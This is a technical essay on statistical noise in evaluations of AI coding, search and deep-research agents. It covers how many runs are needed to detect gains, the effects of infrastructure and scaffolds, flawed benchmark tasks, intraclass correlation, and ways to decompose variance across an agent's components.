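The usual rule is to call a difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equal agents will differ by that much only 5% of the time. But the observed difference also varies around the true one. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of clearing it, δ has to be 0.84 standard errors higher, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Therefore

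δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

With σ at 1.5 points and δ at 1 point, this is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 = 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs of each agent. For a 2-point gain, the result is a quarter of 35.3, or 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs. The table gives the number of runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the study.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
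|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. To detect a 1-point gain at the median spread, a researcher would need 36,000 trajectories across the two agents, more than half as many as the whole study produced. With the single run that most papers report, the smallest gain a researcher could reliably detect is about six points by the formula.

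The formula assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and 11 of the 12 configurations passed a test for this. The one failure isn't worrying, because 12 tests at the 5% level have nearly an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. A bigger problem is that the formula treats σ as known. Estimating it from the same runs requires about one more run per agent in the middle of the table. Where the table calls for a single run, a researcher has to estimate σ from other data, because one run gives no measure of spread.

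σ also varies across benchmarks and agents. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that measurements like these depend on the workload and the system's configuration. *EvoWeb* (2026), which has agents build and change web applications, ran several recent models three times each. On its scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those were the true values, detecting a gain of 0.01 would take three runs of each agent at 0.004 and 98 at 0.025. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, as the researchers acknowledge. Their figures are also a little low because they divided by the number of runs instead of the number of runs minus one.

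A benchmark also becomes less noisy as agents approach a perfect score, because p(1 − p) shrinks. The agents in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for dozens of models run five times each on the same benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 reached 96.6%. At that level, independent luck on 500 tasks can produce a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, but there is also much less room for improvement.

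All these calculations take the 500 tasks as fixed. Extra runs can't remove the uncertainty about how agents would do on other tasks, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows the same statistical advice but studies a single task, with 52 runs of each pairing it compares.

### When the machine changes the score

Extra runs reduce the effect of luck, which varies from run to run, but not the effect of a condition that stays the same, such as the memory of the machine the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports how much such conditions can affect results.

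Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors were causing as many as 6% of the tasks to fail. The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system gave each container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, exactly that amount and killed it as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's provider lets containers briefly use more.

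The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Up to the threefold setting, scores changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. From the threefold setting to no limit, scores rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. With no limit, the agent scored six points higher than under strict limits, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

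The extra resources let the agent use methods that didn't fit within the earlier limits. One task involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models first install a large set of data science packages. This works on a machine with plenty of memory, but on a small one the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and succeed on both machines. So the amount of memory can change which model looks better.

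Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own scaffold. Removing the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by roughly 5–10% across models, though their test doesn't separate the effects of the two limits. On SWE-bench, Anthropic varied the memory up to five times the baseline, using 227 problems with ten runs each, and scores rose by 1.54 points. The post gives no significance test. If the runs varied about as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard error would be about one point, so the rise alone would be weak evidence. Scores also went up at every step, which strengthens the evidence.

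Averaging can't remove such an effect. Suppose a run's score is μ + b + e, where μ is the agent's true score on a reference machine, b is the effect of the machine used, and e is the random variation in that run. Averaging n runs reduces the typical size of the random part from σ to σ/√n, but b is the same in every run, so all of it remains in the average.

Suppose two equally good agents score six points apart because one has unlimited resources and the other has strict limits. With σ at 1.5 points, a single run of each gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so a careful reader might still doubt the difference. After 36 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.35 points, and the 95% confidence interval is typically about 5.3 to 6.7 points. The extra runs make the effect of the resource limits look like a firmly established difference between the agents.

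Averaging does help with conditions that change between runs. Anthropic noticed, but didn't formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Running one agent at night and its rival at noon adds this difference to b, while spreading both agents' runs over several times and days makes it part of e. To deal with differences between machines, evaluators can give both agents the same ones and publish the guaranteed resources and the resource limit at which the system kills the container. Until they do, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points.

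The scaffold is also part of the configuration, and it can affect scores far more than memory does. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Ten runs in R2E-Gym alone would have given a precise average without showing that the same model could score almost 29 points higher in nano-agent. Scores rose significantly when the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its default chart now leaves out earlier results.

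A configuration effect can still be signal for some purposes. A company that will run its agent on small machines wants to know the score under strict limits, and the six-point difference gives it a reason to buy more memory.

### Variance on a flawed benchmark

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had serious flaws in the tests or the description. For one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

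Other evaluators also doubt the benchmark. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review patches and found that many patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not be merged (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). There is no obvious replacement. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

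The flaws don't undermine the basic finding of Bjarnason and colleagues, who asked whether an unchanged agent gets the same score twice. Every run used the same 500 tasks and the same tests, so an unfair test was equally unfair in all ten runs.

But the flaws can change the size of the spread. A task that no agent can pass always adds a zero, and one whose fix the model has memorised nearly always adds a success, so both make the scores look steadier. If 82 of the 500 tasks were impossible, removing them would raise a standard deviation of 1.5 points to 1.8, because the same variation in the number of tasks passed would be divided by 418 instead of 500. Other flaws make the scores vary more. When a test requires a particular function name, a run may pass or fail depending on whether the agent happens to choose it, which has little to do with programming. Nobody has measured which effect is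 larger, so the 1.5 points are a poor guide to the spread on a benchmark with fewer flaws.

The flaws matter more for interpreting a gain. About 82 tasks had defects that OpenAI's reviewers thought made them extremely difficult or impossible, yet Claude Opus 5 fails only about 17 of the 500 in a typical run, so it must pass at least 65 of the 82. It may be better at guessing what the tests require, or it may have seen the answers in training. Nine runs of each agent can show that a 2-point gain is repeatable, but a model that had memorized ten more of the published fixes would produce the same gain just as reliably.

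## Sixty-four runs of search agents: separating task difficulty from inconsistency

When an agent gets a question wrong, the question may be too hard for it, or the agent may have had an unlucky run. It takes repeated runs to tell which. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked how far to trust a benchmark score from a single run. They ran search agents 64 times on each question and summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), a statistic from medicine and psychology.

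The questions came from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions have short answers, but finding them can take web searches, calculations and other tools. The researchers used 53 from Level 1, which need at most five steps, 86 from Level 2, and 26 from Level 3, which has no step limit. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents, and the researchers picked 50 of the 824 at random. The main comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. A run that took more than two minutes counted as wrong, and another model, o4-mini, judged the answers. Changes in the search results or in the judge's verdicts therefore count as inconsistency too.

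### Dividing the variance in two

Let p(i) again be the agent's probability of solving task i, and μ the average of these probabilities. The variance over repeated runs on task i is p(i)(1 − p(i)). The within-task variance, W, is the average of this over all the tasks:

W = μ − mean of p(i)²

The between-task variance, B, is the variance of the probabilities themselves:

B = mean of p(i)² − μ²

Adding the two cancels the mean of p(i)² and leaves

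B + W = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

For pass-or-fail tasks, the total variance therefore depends only on the average score. The ICC is the share of the total that lies between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The three imaginary coding agents with a pass@1 of 0.70 all have a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the agent with a 0.7 chance of solving each task, B and the ICC are both zero. For the agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks, W is zero and the ICC is 1. For the agent with a 0.9 chance on half the tasks and a 0.5 chance on the rest, W is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, which leaves 0.04 for B and gives an ICC of 0.19.

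Real tests with equal averages can differ in the same way. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set has word problems about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next.

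The ICC is also the correlation between two runs' results on the same task. If one run succeeds, the chance that another will succeed is μ + ICC × (1 − μ). If the first run fails, the chance is μ × (1 − ICC). With an ICC of zero, the first run's result doesn't help predict the second's.

### The results on GAIA

The accuracies, between-task variances and ICCs below are from Mustahsan and colleagues. The other two columns are calculated from the paper's figures. Two runs disagree when one succeeds and the other fails. The probability of this is 2p(i)(1 − p(i)) on task i, and 2W on average across tasks.

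| GAIA level | Agent | Accuracy | B | W | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 | 19% |

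If GPT-4o solves a Level 3 question once, it has only a 35% chance of solving it again, compared with 79% for GPT-5. A single run is therefore much more informative about which Level 3 questions GPT-5 can solve than about which ones GPT-4o can.

The ICC started high and fell as the researchers added runs. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it was 0.428 after two runs, 0.341 after eight and 0.304 after 64. The researchers attribute the fall to regression to the mean, and judge that the ICC settles after about 8 to 16 runs on Levels 1 and 2 and about 32 on Level 3.

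Most of the fall in ICC comes from the paper's formula, which estimates B from the variance of the tasks' average scores. An average of m runs still contains some luck, which adds W/m to the estimate. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, B would be zero, but with two runs per task the formula would typically give an ICC of about a third. Applying the usual correction, subtracting W/m, to the published figures brings the two-run ICC within 0.02 of the 64-run ICC in five of the six cases. For GPT-5 on Level 3, the two values are 0.628 and 0.627. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where they are 0.20 and 0.30.

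An ICC can stop changing as runs are added and still be imprecise, because more runs only improve the estimate for these particular questions. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of 0.03 or less. With 26 questions and an ICC near 0.63, the standard large-sample approximation gives a standard error of about 0.07, however many runs there are.

### Why a higher ICC doesn't mean a more reliable agent

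Mustahsan and colleagues also propose that developers who want to replace one agent inside a larger system should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too.

A simple case breaks this rule. Suppose the old agent always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half, and the new one solves every task 95% of the time. The old agent has an ICC of 1. The new one succeeds equally often on every task, so B is zero and its ICC is 0. Under the rule, a developer should distrust an upgrade that raises accuracy from 50% to 95%. Even someone who needs four successes in a row on the same task would do better with the new agent, whose pass^4 is 0.95⁴ = 81%, against 50% for the old one. (An agent that solved everything every time would have no ICC at all, since the formula would divide zero by zero.)

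The rule does reflect a real concern. The old agent's failures are predictable, so a developer who knows which half of the tasks it fails can send those to a human. But the ICC doesn't identify those tasks, and predictability doesn't reduce the number the agent fails.

The ICC can also rise when runs become less consistent. On Level 3 it doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which the researchers describe as a dramatic improvement in consistency. But the within-task variance more than doubled as well, and two runs of GPT-5 disagree about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's runs rarely disagree because it fails nearly every Level 3 question. Disagreement barely changed on Level 2 and fell only on Level 1.

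On Level 3, GPT-5 has a 35% chance of solving a question twice in a row, against 2% for GPT-4o, so these results don't make it the worse agent. For a user who needs repeated success, this figure, called pass^2, is more useful than within-task variance, which may be low only because the agent keeps failing. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the within-task variance next to the ICC, but their main tables leave it out.

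Lowering the temperature can raise the ICC without making a model more accurate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, so the ICC is 1/3. At temperature zero, the model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, so the ICC rises to 1 while average accuracy stays at 50%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can turn variation between runs, which averaging would remove, into variation between questions, which remains however many runs are averaged.

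*Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* uses the ICC to assess whether brain scans can tell people apart. The ICC rises if the scans become more precise, but also if the participants differ more, for example because their ages are further apart. In the GAIA test, the questions take the place of the participants. A high ICC therefore means that one run is a good guide to which questions are hard for this agent. Adding some very easy and very hard questions would raise the ICC even if the agent didn't change.

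Runs can also be grouped by the agent's configuration, as Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) did in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. Their coding agent had to find and operate published scientific models on four tasks in astronomy and genomics. They varied the information it had, its reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and its underlying model. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration. That share is noise to someone choosing between configurations. It depends on how much the tested configurations differed, because if they had been nearly identical, almost all the variance would have been due to chance.

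### Three standard errors for one score

GPT-5's 44.2% on Level 3 comes from 1,664 runs, 64 on each of 26 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues give a simple formula for the standard error of a score, √(μ(1 − μ)/(Nm)), where μ is the score, N is the number of tasks and m is the number of runs on each. For GPT-5's score, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points.

This formula treats all 1,664 runs as independent. But if GPT-5 has solved a question in all of its first 60 runs, it will probably solve it in the last four. Miller treats related results like these as a cluster, so on GAIA each question is a cluster of 64 runs. In his example, a reading test called DROP with many questions about each passage, allowing for the clusters made the standard error about three times as large.

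Miller asks readers to imagine that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

variance = B/N + W/(Nm)

The B/N term comes from which questions happened to be on the test, and the rest comes from random variation between runs. If the questions are fixed, B/N drops out. The paper doesn't compare the resulting standard errors, but its figures are enough to calculate all three.

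| Standard error | Calculation | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points | √(0.094/1,664) | Someone wants GPT-5's long-run score on these 26 questions |
| 7.8 points | √(0.160/26) | Someone wants its score on Level 3 questions in general |
| 1.2 points | √(0.247/1,664) | Someone wants its score on such questions in general, and it has answered 1,664 different ones once each |

A standard error of 1.2 points would be correct only for a test that nobody ran. It is too large if the score describes only the 26 fixed questions, and far too small if it describes questions in general. (The variance of 0.160 in the middle row comes from averages over 64 runs, so it already includes the small amount of chance variation left in those averages.) The simple formula did not affect the paper's published interval for this score, 28.1% to 60.4%, which matches a standard error of 7.8 points. Elsewhere,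 the paper cites Miller's warning against pooling runs.

NIST calls the score on the fixed questions benchmark accuracy and the score on all similar questions generalized accuracy. It found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Which one matters depends on the use. Wang compares the fixed case to a driving theory test with published questions, where the only aim is to know those questions. A company choosing a search agent will ask it other questions, so the 7.8-point figure is the relevant one. Even that may be too small, because GAIA's questions aren't a random sample of those the company's staff will ask.

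The same distinction applies to FRAMES, where GPT-5 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 63.5%. GPT-5's ICC was lower (0.496 versus 0.735), so the gain doesn't count under the proposed rule. But on the 50 fixed questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the 13.8-point gain is almost certainly real.

For FRAMES questions in general, the standard error is about 7.2 points if the two agents' results are treated as unrelated, and the gain falls just short of significance. But both agents answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each question and analysing the differences, which cancels out the difficulty they share. This test doesn't use the ICC. If the agents' average scores on each question had a correlation of 0.5, a value Miller uses in an example, the standard error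 would fall to 5.3 points and the gain would be clearly significant.

### From a standard deviation to an ICC

With one run per task, the fixed-question formula becomes √(W/N), which is the run-to-run standard deviation of the score. A published standard deviation can therefore be turned into an ICC. Bjarnason and colleagues don't report ICCs, but they give a mean of 31.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point for one coding agent on 500 tasks. This gives

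W = 500 × 0.010² = 0.050

B + W = 0.314 × 0.686 = 0.215

ICC = 1 − 0.050/0.215 = 0.77

By this estimate, two runs of the agent give different results on 10% of the tasks, or about 50, even though their totals typically differ by only a few tasks.

The conversion assumes that results on different tasks vary independently. If a slow server makes an agent fail many tasks in the same run, the standard deviation will include that shared effect, making W too high and the ICC too low. With only ten runs, the standard deviation could also be off by a quarter, which would put the ICC anywhere from 0.64 to 0.87.

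Task-by-task results give a much more precise estimate than total scores. Wang compares the two methods on a hypothetical test with 100 questions and five runs, where the agent has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the task-by-task results.

### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator who can afford 400 runs could give an agent 100 tasks four times each or 10 tasks 40 times each. In Miller's formula, W is divided by the total number of runs, which is 400 either way. Only B/N changes, so more tasks are better. Mustahsan and colleagues work this out for a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Setting W to 1 and B to 5 gives

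100 tasks: √(5/100 + 1/400) = 0.229

10 tasks: √(5/10 + 1/400) = 0.709

The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks. The researchers call a ratio of five typical, but it implies an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured. The conclusion hardly changes with GPT-5's variances from Level 3, which give a standard error of 4.3 points with 100 tasks instead of 12.7, a reduction of 66%.

By the same formula, 400 tasks with one run each would be even better, at 2.5 points, but the evaluator could no longer tell inconsistency from difficulty. Two runs on each of 200 tasks would give 3.2 points and still allow an estimate of W.

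When there are no more tasks to add, only extra runs can reduce the standard error for questions in general, and each one soon makes little difference. Miller advises stopping when W/m is much smaller than B. On the 26 Level 3 questions, GPT-5's standard error for questions in general would be about 9.9 points with one run per question, 8.4 with four and 7.8 with 64. The standard error for those 26 questions alone keeps falling with more runs.

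Extra runs are also more useful for comparing two similar agents on the same tasks, because much of the effect of task difficulty cancels out. Wang found that luck in the runs usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two versions of a model trained separately from the same checkpoint, the standard error due to the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the one due to luck in the runs. Averaging 36 runs per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. With those proportions, spreading 400 runs per model over 100 tasks instead of 10 would lower the standard error of the difference by only 27%.

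## Deep research agents: how much comes from search, summarising and reasoning

A deep research agent takes a question, searches the web over several rounds and writes a report with citations. Two runs on the same question can reach different conclusions, mention different facts and cite different pages. A developer who wants repeatable reports needs to know which part of the agent to work on. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) treat every difference between runs as noise and try to find where it enters by letting one part of the agent vary at a time.

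### An agent in three parts

In their model, the agent starts each round by writing a search query based on the question and what it has established so far. It condenses the pages the search returns into notes, works out which findings the evidence now supports, and either searches again or stops. The agent's knowledge after round t is a row of zeros and ones, one for each finding that could bear on the question. Each entry starts at zero and becomes one when the agent has evidence for that finding. Query writing, summarising and reasoning each involve a random draw, so each can change the row.

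Zhai and colleagues call variation "propagated" if a run inherits it from earlier rounds and "intrinsic" if it arises in the current round. Suppose one run finds a company's annual report in round 1 and another finds a newspaper article. Their round 2 queries will probably differ even if the model makes no further random choices, and that difference is propagated. If two runs enter round 2 with identical notes but write different queries, the difference is intrinsic. By round 3 the runs have inherited that difference, so it counts as propagated, which makes the two kinds of variation hard to separate in a finished run.

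To score the variation, the researchers run the agent ten times on each question. A language model extracts the final answer, the citations and the individual factual claims from each report, and groups claims that state the same fact. For each of the three, a report becomes a row of zeros and ones, x(i), scaled to length 1. The score is half the average squared distance between two runs:

V = ½ × average of ‖x(i) − x(j)‖² over all pairs of runs

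For answers, V is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If seven runs give one answer and three give another, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree and V is 0.47. For findings and citations, a pair of reports that have a and b items and share s of them contributes 1 − s/√(ab), which is 1 if they share none. Two reports with ten and nine findings that share nine score 0.05, and two with 100 and 99 that share 99 score 0.005.

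### Sampling one part at a time

The test agent follows the design of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, and uses the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. It answered 20 questions from WebWalkerQA, which tests whether agents can find information spread over web pages. The researchers set the temperature of one part of the agent to 0.5 or 1, either in a single round (1, 2 or 3) or in all three, and left all other temperatures at zero. To keep the search engine from adding variation, they used a service designed to return the same results for the same query, and finished all the runs within 50 hours.

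The table averages their scores over both temperatures. The rows for the three parts also average over the rounds, and the rows for the rounds average over the parts.

| What the agent sampled | Answers | Findings | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| One part, round 1 only | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| One part, round 2 only | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
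| One part, round 3 only | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| One part, rounds 1 to 3 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Sampling the reasoning caused the most variation on all three measures, but when the randomness occurred mattered more than which part of the agent it affected. Randomness in round 1 alone produced almost as much variation as randomness in all three rounds. Zhai and colleagues conclude that early differences carry forward and that developers should stabilise the first steps. Part of the gap between early and late rounds may also arise because a run that stops after two rounds can't vary in the third. But when the agent sampled only its queries at temperature 0.5, the answers disagreed in 36% or 37% of pairs, whichever round the sampling was in.

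The ranking of the parts is less secure. In this agent the model reasons about what it knows and writes the next query in the same loop, so different reasoning leads to different searches. Some of the variation credited to reasoning therefore reaches the report through the search results. The same temperature also doesn't add the same amount of randomness to each part. A query is usually a few words and a passage of reasoning may be hundreds, so sampling has many more chances to change the reasoning. With 20 questions and no margins of error, a gap of 0.41 to 0.49 could also be partly luck.

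Zhai and colleagues also report no baseline runs of this test agent with every part at temperature zero, so nobody can tell how much it would have varied anyway. The lowest disagreement on answers in any condition was 0.28, and some or all of that could be background variation from the server. If the background is zero, sampling the reasoning causes about a fifth more disagreement than sampling the queries. If it is 0.25 and adds to the other variation, sampling the reasoning adds 0.24 and sampling the queries adds 0.16, so the reasoning causes nearly 50% more.

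The researchers also report that findings varied much more than citations, with averages of 0.76 and 0.44. They infer that the agent retrieves fairly consistent sources but interprets them inconsistently. The scoring may explain some of this difference. A report had around 90 findings and six or seven citations. Two citations match if their web addresses do, but a language model has to judge whether two findings state the same fact, and every match it misses counts as variation. The citations also show only the pages an agent chose to cite, which may be a small part of what it read.

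### Holding the search results fixed

These experiments start with a quiet agent and add one source of randomness. The more general method starts with the ordinary agent, holds one component fixed, repeats the run and sees how much variance is left. If Y is the agent's result and T is everything its tools returned, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|T)] + Var(E[Y|T])

E[Var(Y|T)] is the variance among runs with the same tool results, averaged over the possible tool results. Var(E[Y|T]) is the variance in the agent's average result across different tool results. This is the same split as within-task and between-task variance, with recorded tool results in place of tasks.

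Suppose an agent has to find out how many shops a company has. In half the runs, the search returns only the company's own page, which lists 10. In the other half, it also returns a newer article, which lists 18. Independently, the agent takes the first figure it sees in half the runs and the newest in the other half, so there are four equally likely combinations.

| Search results | Agent takes the first figure | Agent takes the newest figure |
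|---|---|---|
| Company page only | 10 | 10 |
| Company page and article | 10 | 18 |

The average answer is 12 and the variance is (4 + 4 + 4 + 36)/4 = 12. If the search returns only the company page, the answer is always 10 and the variance is zero. If it returns both pages, the answers are 10 and 18, with an average of 14 and a variance of 16. The variance with the search results fixed therefore averages (0 + 16)/2 = 8. The two averages, 10 and 14, have a variance of 4, which brings the total to 8 + 4 = 12. By this calculation, search causes a third of the variance and the model causes two thirds.

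To measure this on a real agent, a developer would record the tool results of several runs and replay each recording several times. One recording isn't enough, because replaying only the company page would remove the variation and make the search engine seem responsible for all of it, while replaying both pages would raise the variance from 12 to 16. The variance between the recordings' averages also includes some random variation from the replays. As with averages over repeated runs of a task, the developer has to subtract this, which is E[Var(Y|T)]/m for m replays of each recording. With four replays, the example would typically give 4 + 8/4 = 6 for search before the subtraction. If the question is ambiguous, the variation attributed to the model includes differences in how it interprets the question.

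### Why the shares depend on the order

The calculation could also start by fixing the model's choice. If the agent always takes the first figure, the answer is 10 and the variance is zero. If it always takes the newest, the answer is 10 or 18 and the variance is 16. The average variance is again 8, but it is now attributed to search because it remains when the model's choice is fixed. Search then accounts for two thirds of the total variance and the model for one third.

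Both calculations are correct. The agent answers 18 only when the search returns the article and the agent prefers the newest figure, so some of the variance comes from the combination. Search alone accounts for 4, the model alone for 4, and their interaction for another 4. Whichever component the developer fixes first is credited with only its own 4, and the other is credited with 8, because its share includes the interaction. Averaging over the two orders gives 6 each, which is a reasonable convention, but reporting the three numbers separately loses less information. If there is no interaction, the order makes no difference.

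Adding one source of randomness at a time to an agent that is otherwise held fixed can miss an interaction. If the model at temperature zero always takes the first figure, changing the search results has no effect. If the frozen search returns only the company page, sampling the model has no effect either. Both tests would show zero variance, even though the agent's variance is 12 when search and sampling vary together.

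Zhai and colleagues also use the law of total variance, applying it in the order in which the agent works. Their formula first separates propagated variation from intrinsic variation, then divides the intrinsic part between the query, the summary and the reasoning. It assumes that the same query always returns the same pages. Because reasoning comes last, the formula attributes to it any variation that occurs only when an unusual query and an unusual inference combine. This order is natural, since a summary can't exist before its query, but it favours the finding that reasoning matters most.

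The researchers do not calculate these terms in their experiments. They say that would mean averaging over every state the agent could reach and every response from the search engine, so they use temperature as an approximation. With the temperature at 1 in all three rounds, the disagreement rate was 0.49 when only the queries were sampled, 0.61 when only the summaries were, and 0.59 when only the reasoning was. These scores can't be read as shares, because they add up to 1.69 and the maximum on the scale is 1.

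### Three ways to steady the agent

Interactions also occur in real agents. Zhai and colleagues tried three changes on a larger model, Qwen3-235B, run through a hosted service, with 20 harder questions from DeepSearchQA. Lowering the temperature did not help in this setup. Two runs gave different answers 62% of the time at temperature 1 and 70% at zero, which the researchers attributed to the rounding effects that Thinking Machines Lab described.

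The first change was to make the agent write its summaries and reasoning in fixed formats, with headings in the reasoning for established facts, open questions, next searches and contradictions. To make the queries more consistent, the agent drew up several independent sets of searches and kept only the searches that appeared in every set, or used the first set if there was no overlap. It drew up fewer sets in later rounds, because early differences seemed to matter more.

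| Change | Accuracy | Answers | Findings | Citations | Average variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Structured summaries | 28% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Structured reasoning | 32% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Both | 36% | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Agreed queries | 32% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| All three | 36% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

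Variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47, a drop of 22 points, or 32% of the starting value. The paper's headline reports this as a 22% reduction. The benefit of each change depended on the others. Structured summaries lowered average variation by only two points on their own, but by six when added to structured reasoning, so a developer who tested them first might have dropped them as useless.

Accuracy rose from 24% to 36%, so the agent's answers don't seem to have got worse as it became steadier. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers the researchers graded. Every accuracy in the comparison is a multiple of 4%, which would be an odd coincidence for averages over 200 runs. If they come from 25 graded answers, the agent went from six correct to nine, which could easily be chance. Accuracy on short-answer questions also doesn't show whether the reports cover less. An agent that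 keeps only the searches it thinks of every time may miss sources that an unusual query would have found.

### When the recording has no answer

Replaying recorded search results works as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the original run searched for "company X number of shops" and the new run searches for "company X store locations 2026", the recording has no result to return. The developer can return the old result, but it answers a query the agent didn't make. Sending the new query to the live search engine lets the search results vary again. Stopping every run that makes a new query discards the runs in which the model behaved differently.

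In the formula, T is supposed to represent the tools, but it also includes some of the model's variation, because the results an agent receives depend on the queries it wrote. The solution is to hold the search engine itself constant, so that each query always returns the same results, even if no earlier run has tried it.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed collection of documents for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. OpenAI's o3 model searched for pages that support each answer, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking them and looking for replacements. The 830 remaining questions have about six supporting documents each. To make the search realistic, the researchers split each question into simpler queries and added pages that Google returned for them. These pages look relevant, but most aren't much use.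 The collection has 100,195 documents.

Fixing the collection lets researchers change the search method and nothing else. With BM25, a traditional method that matches words, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings, it answered 70.1% and made slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1 went from 14.6% to 35.4%. The better search method was therefore worth 14 points to one model and 21 to the other, which is another interaction: there is no single answer to how much of the score comes from search. (These are effects of a changed configuration. Someone who wants the variation between identical runs still has to repeat each combination.)

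*DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers a similar service for open-ended research. One tool searches two large, fixed collections of web pages, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb, and another fetches the pages, so an agent can work without using the live web.

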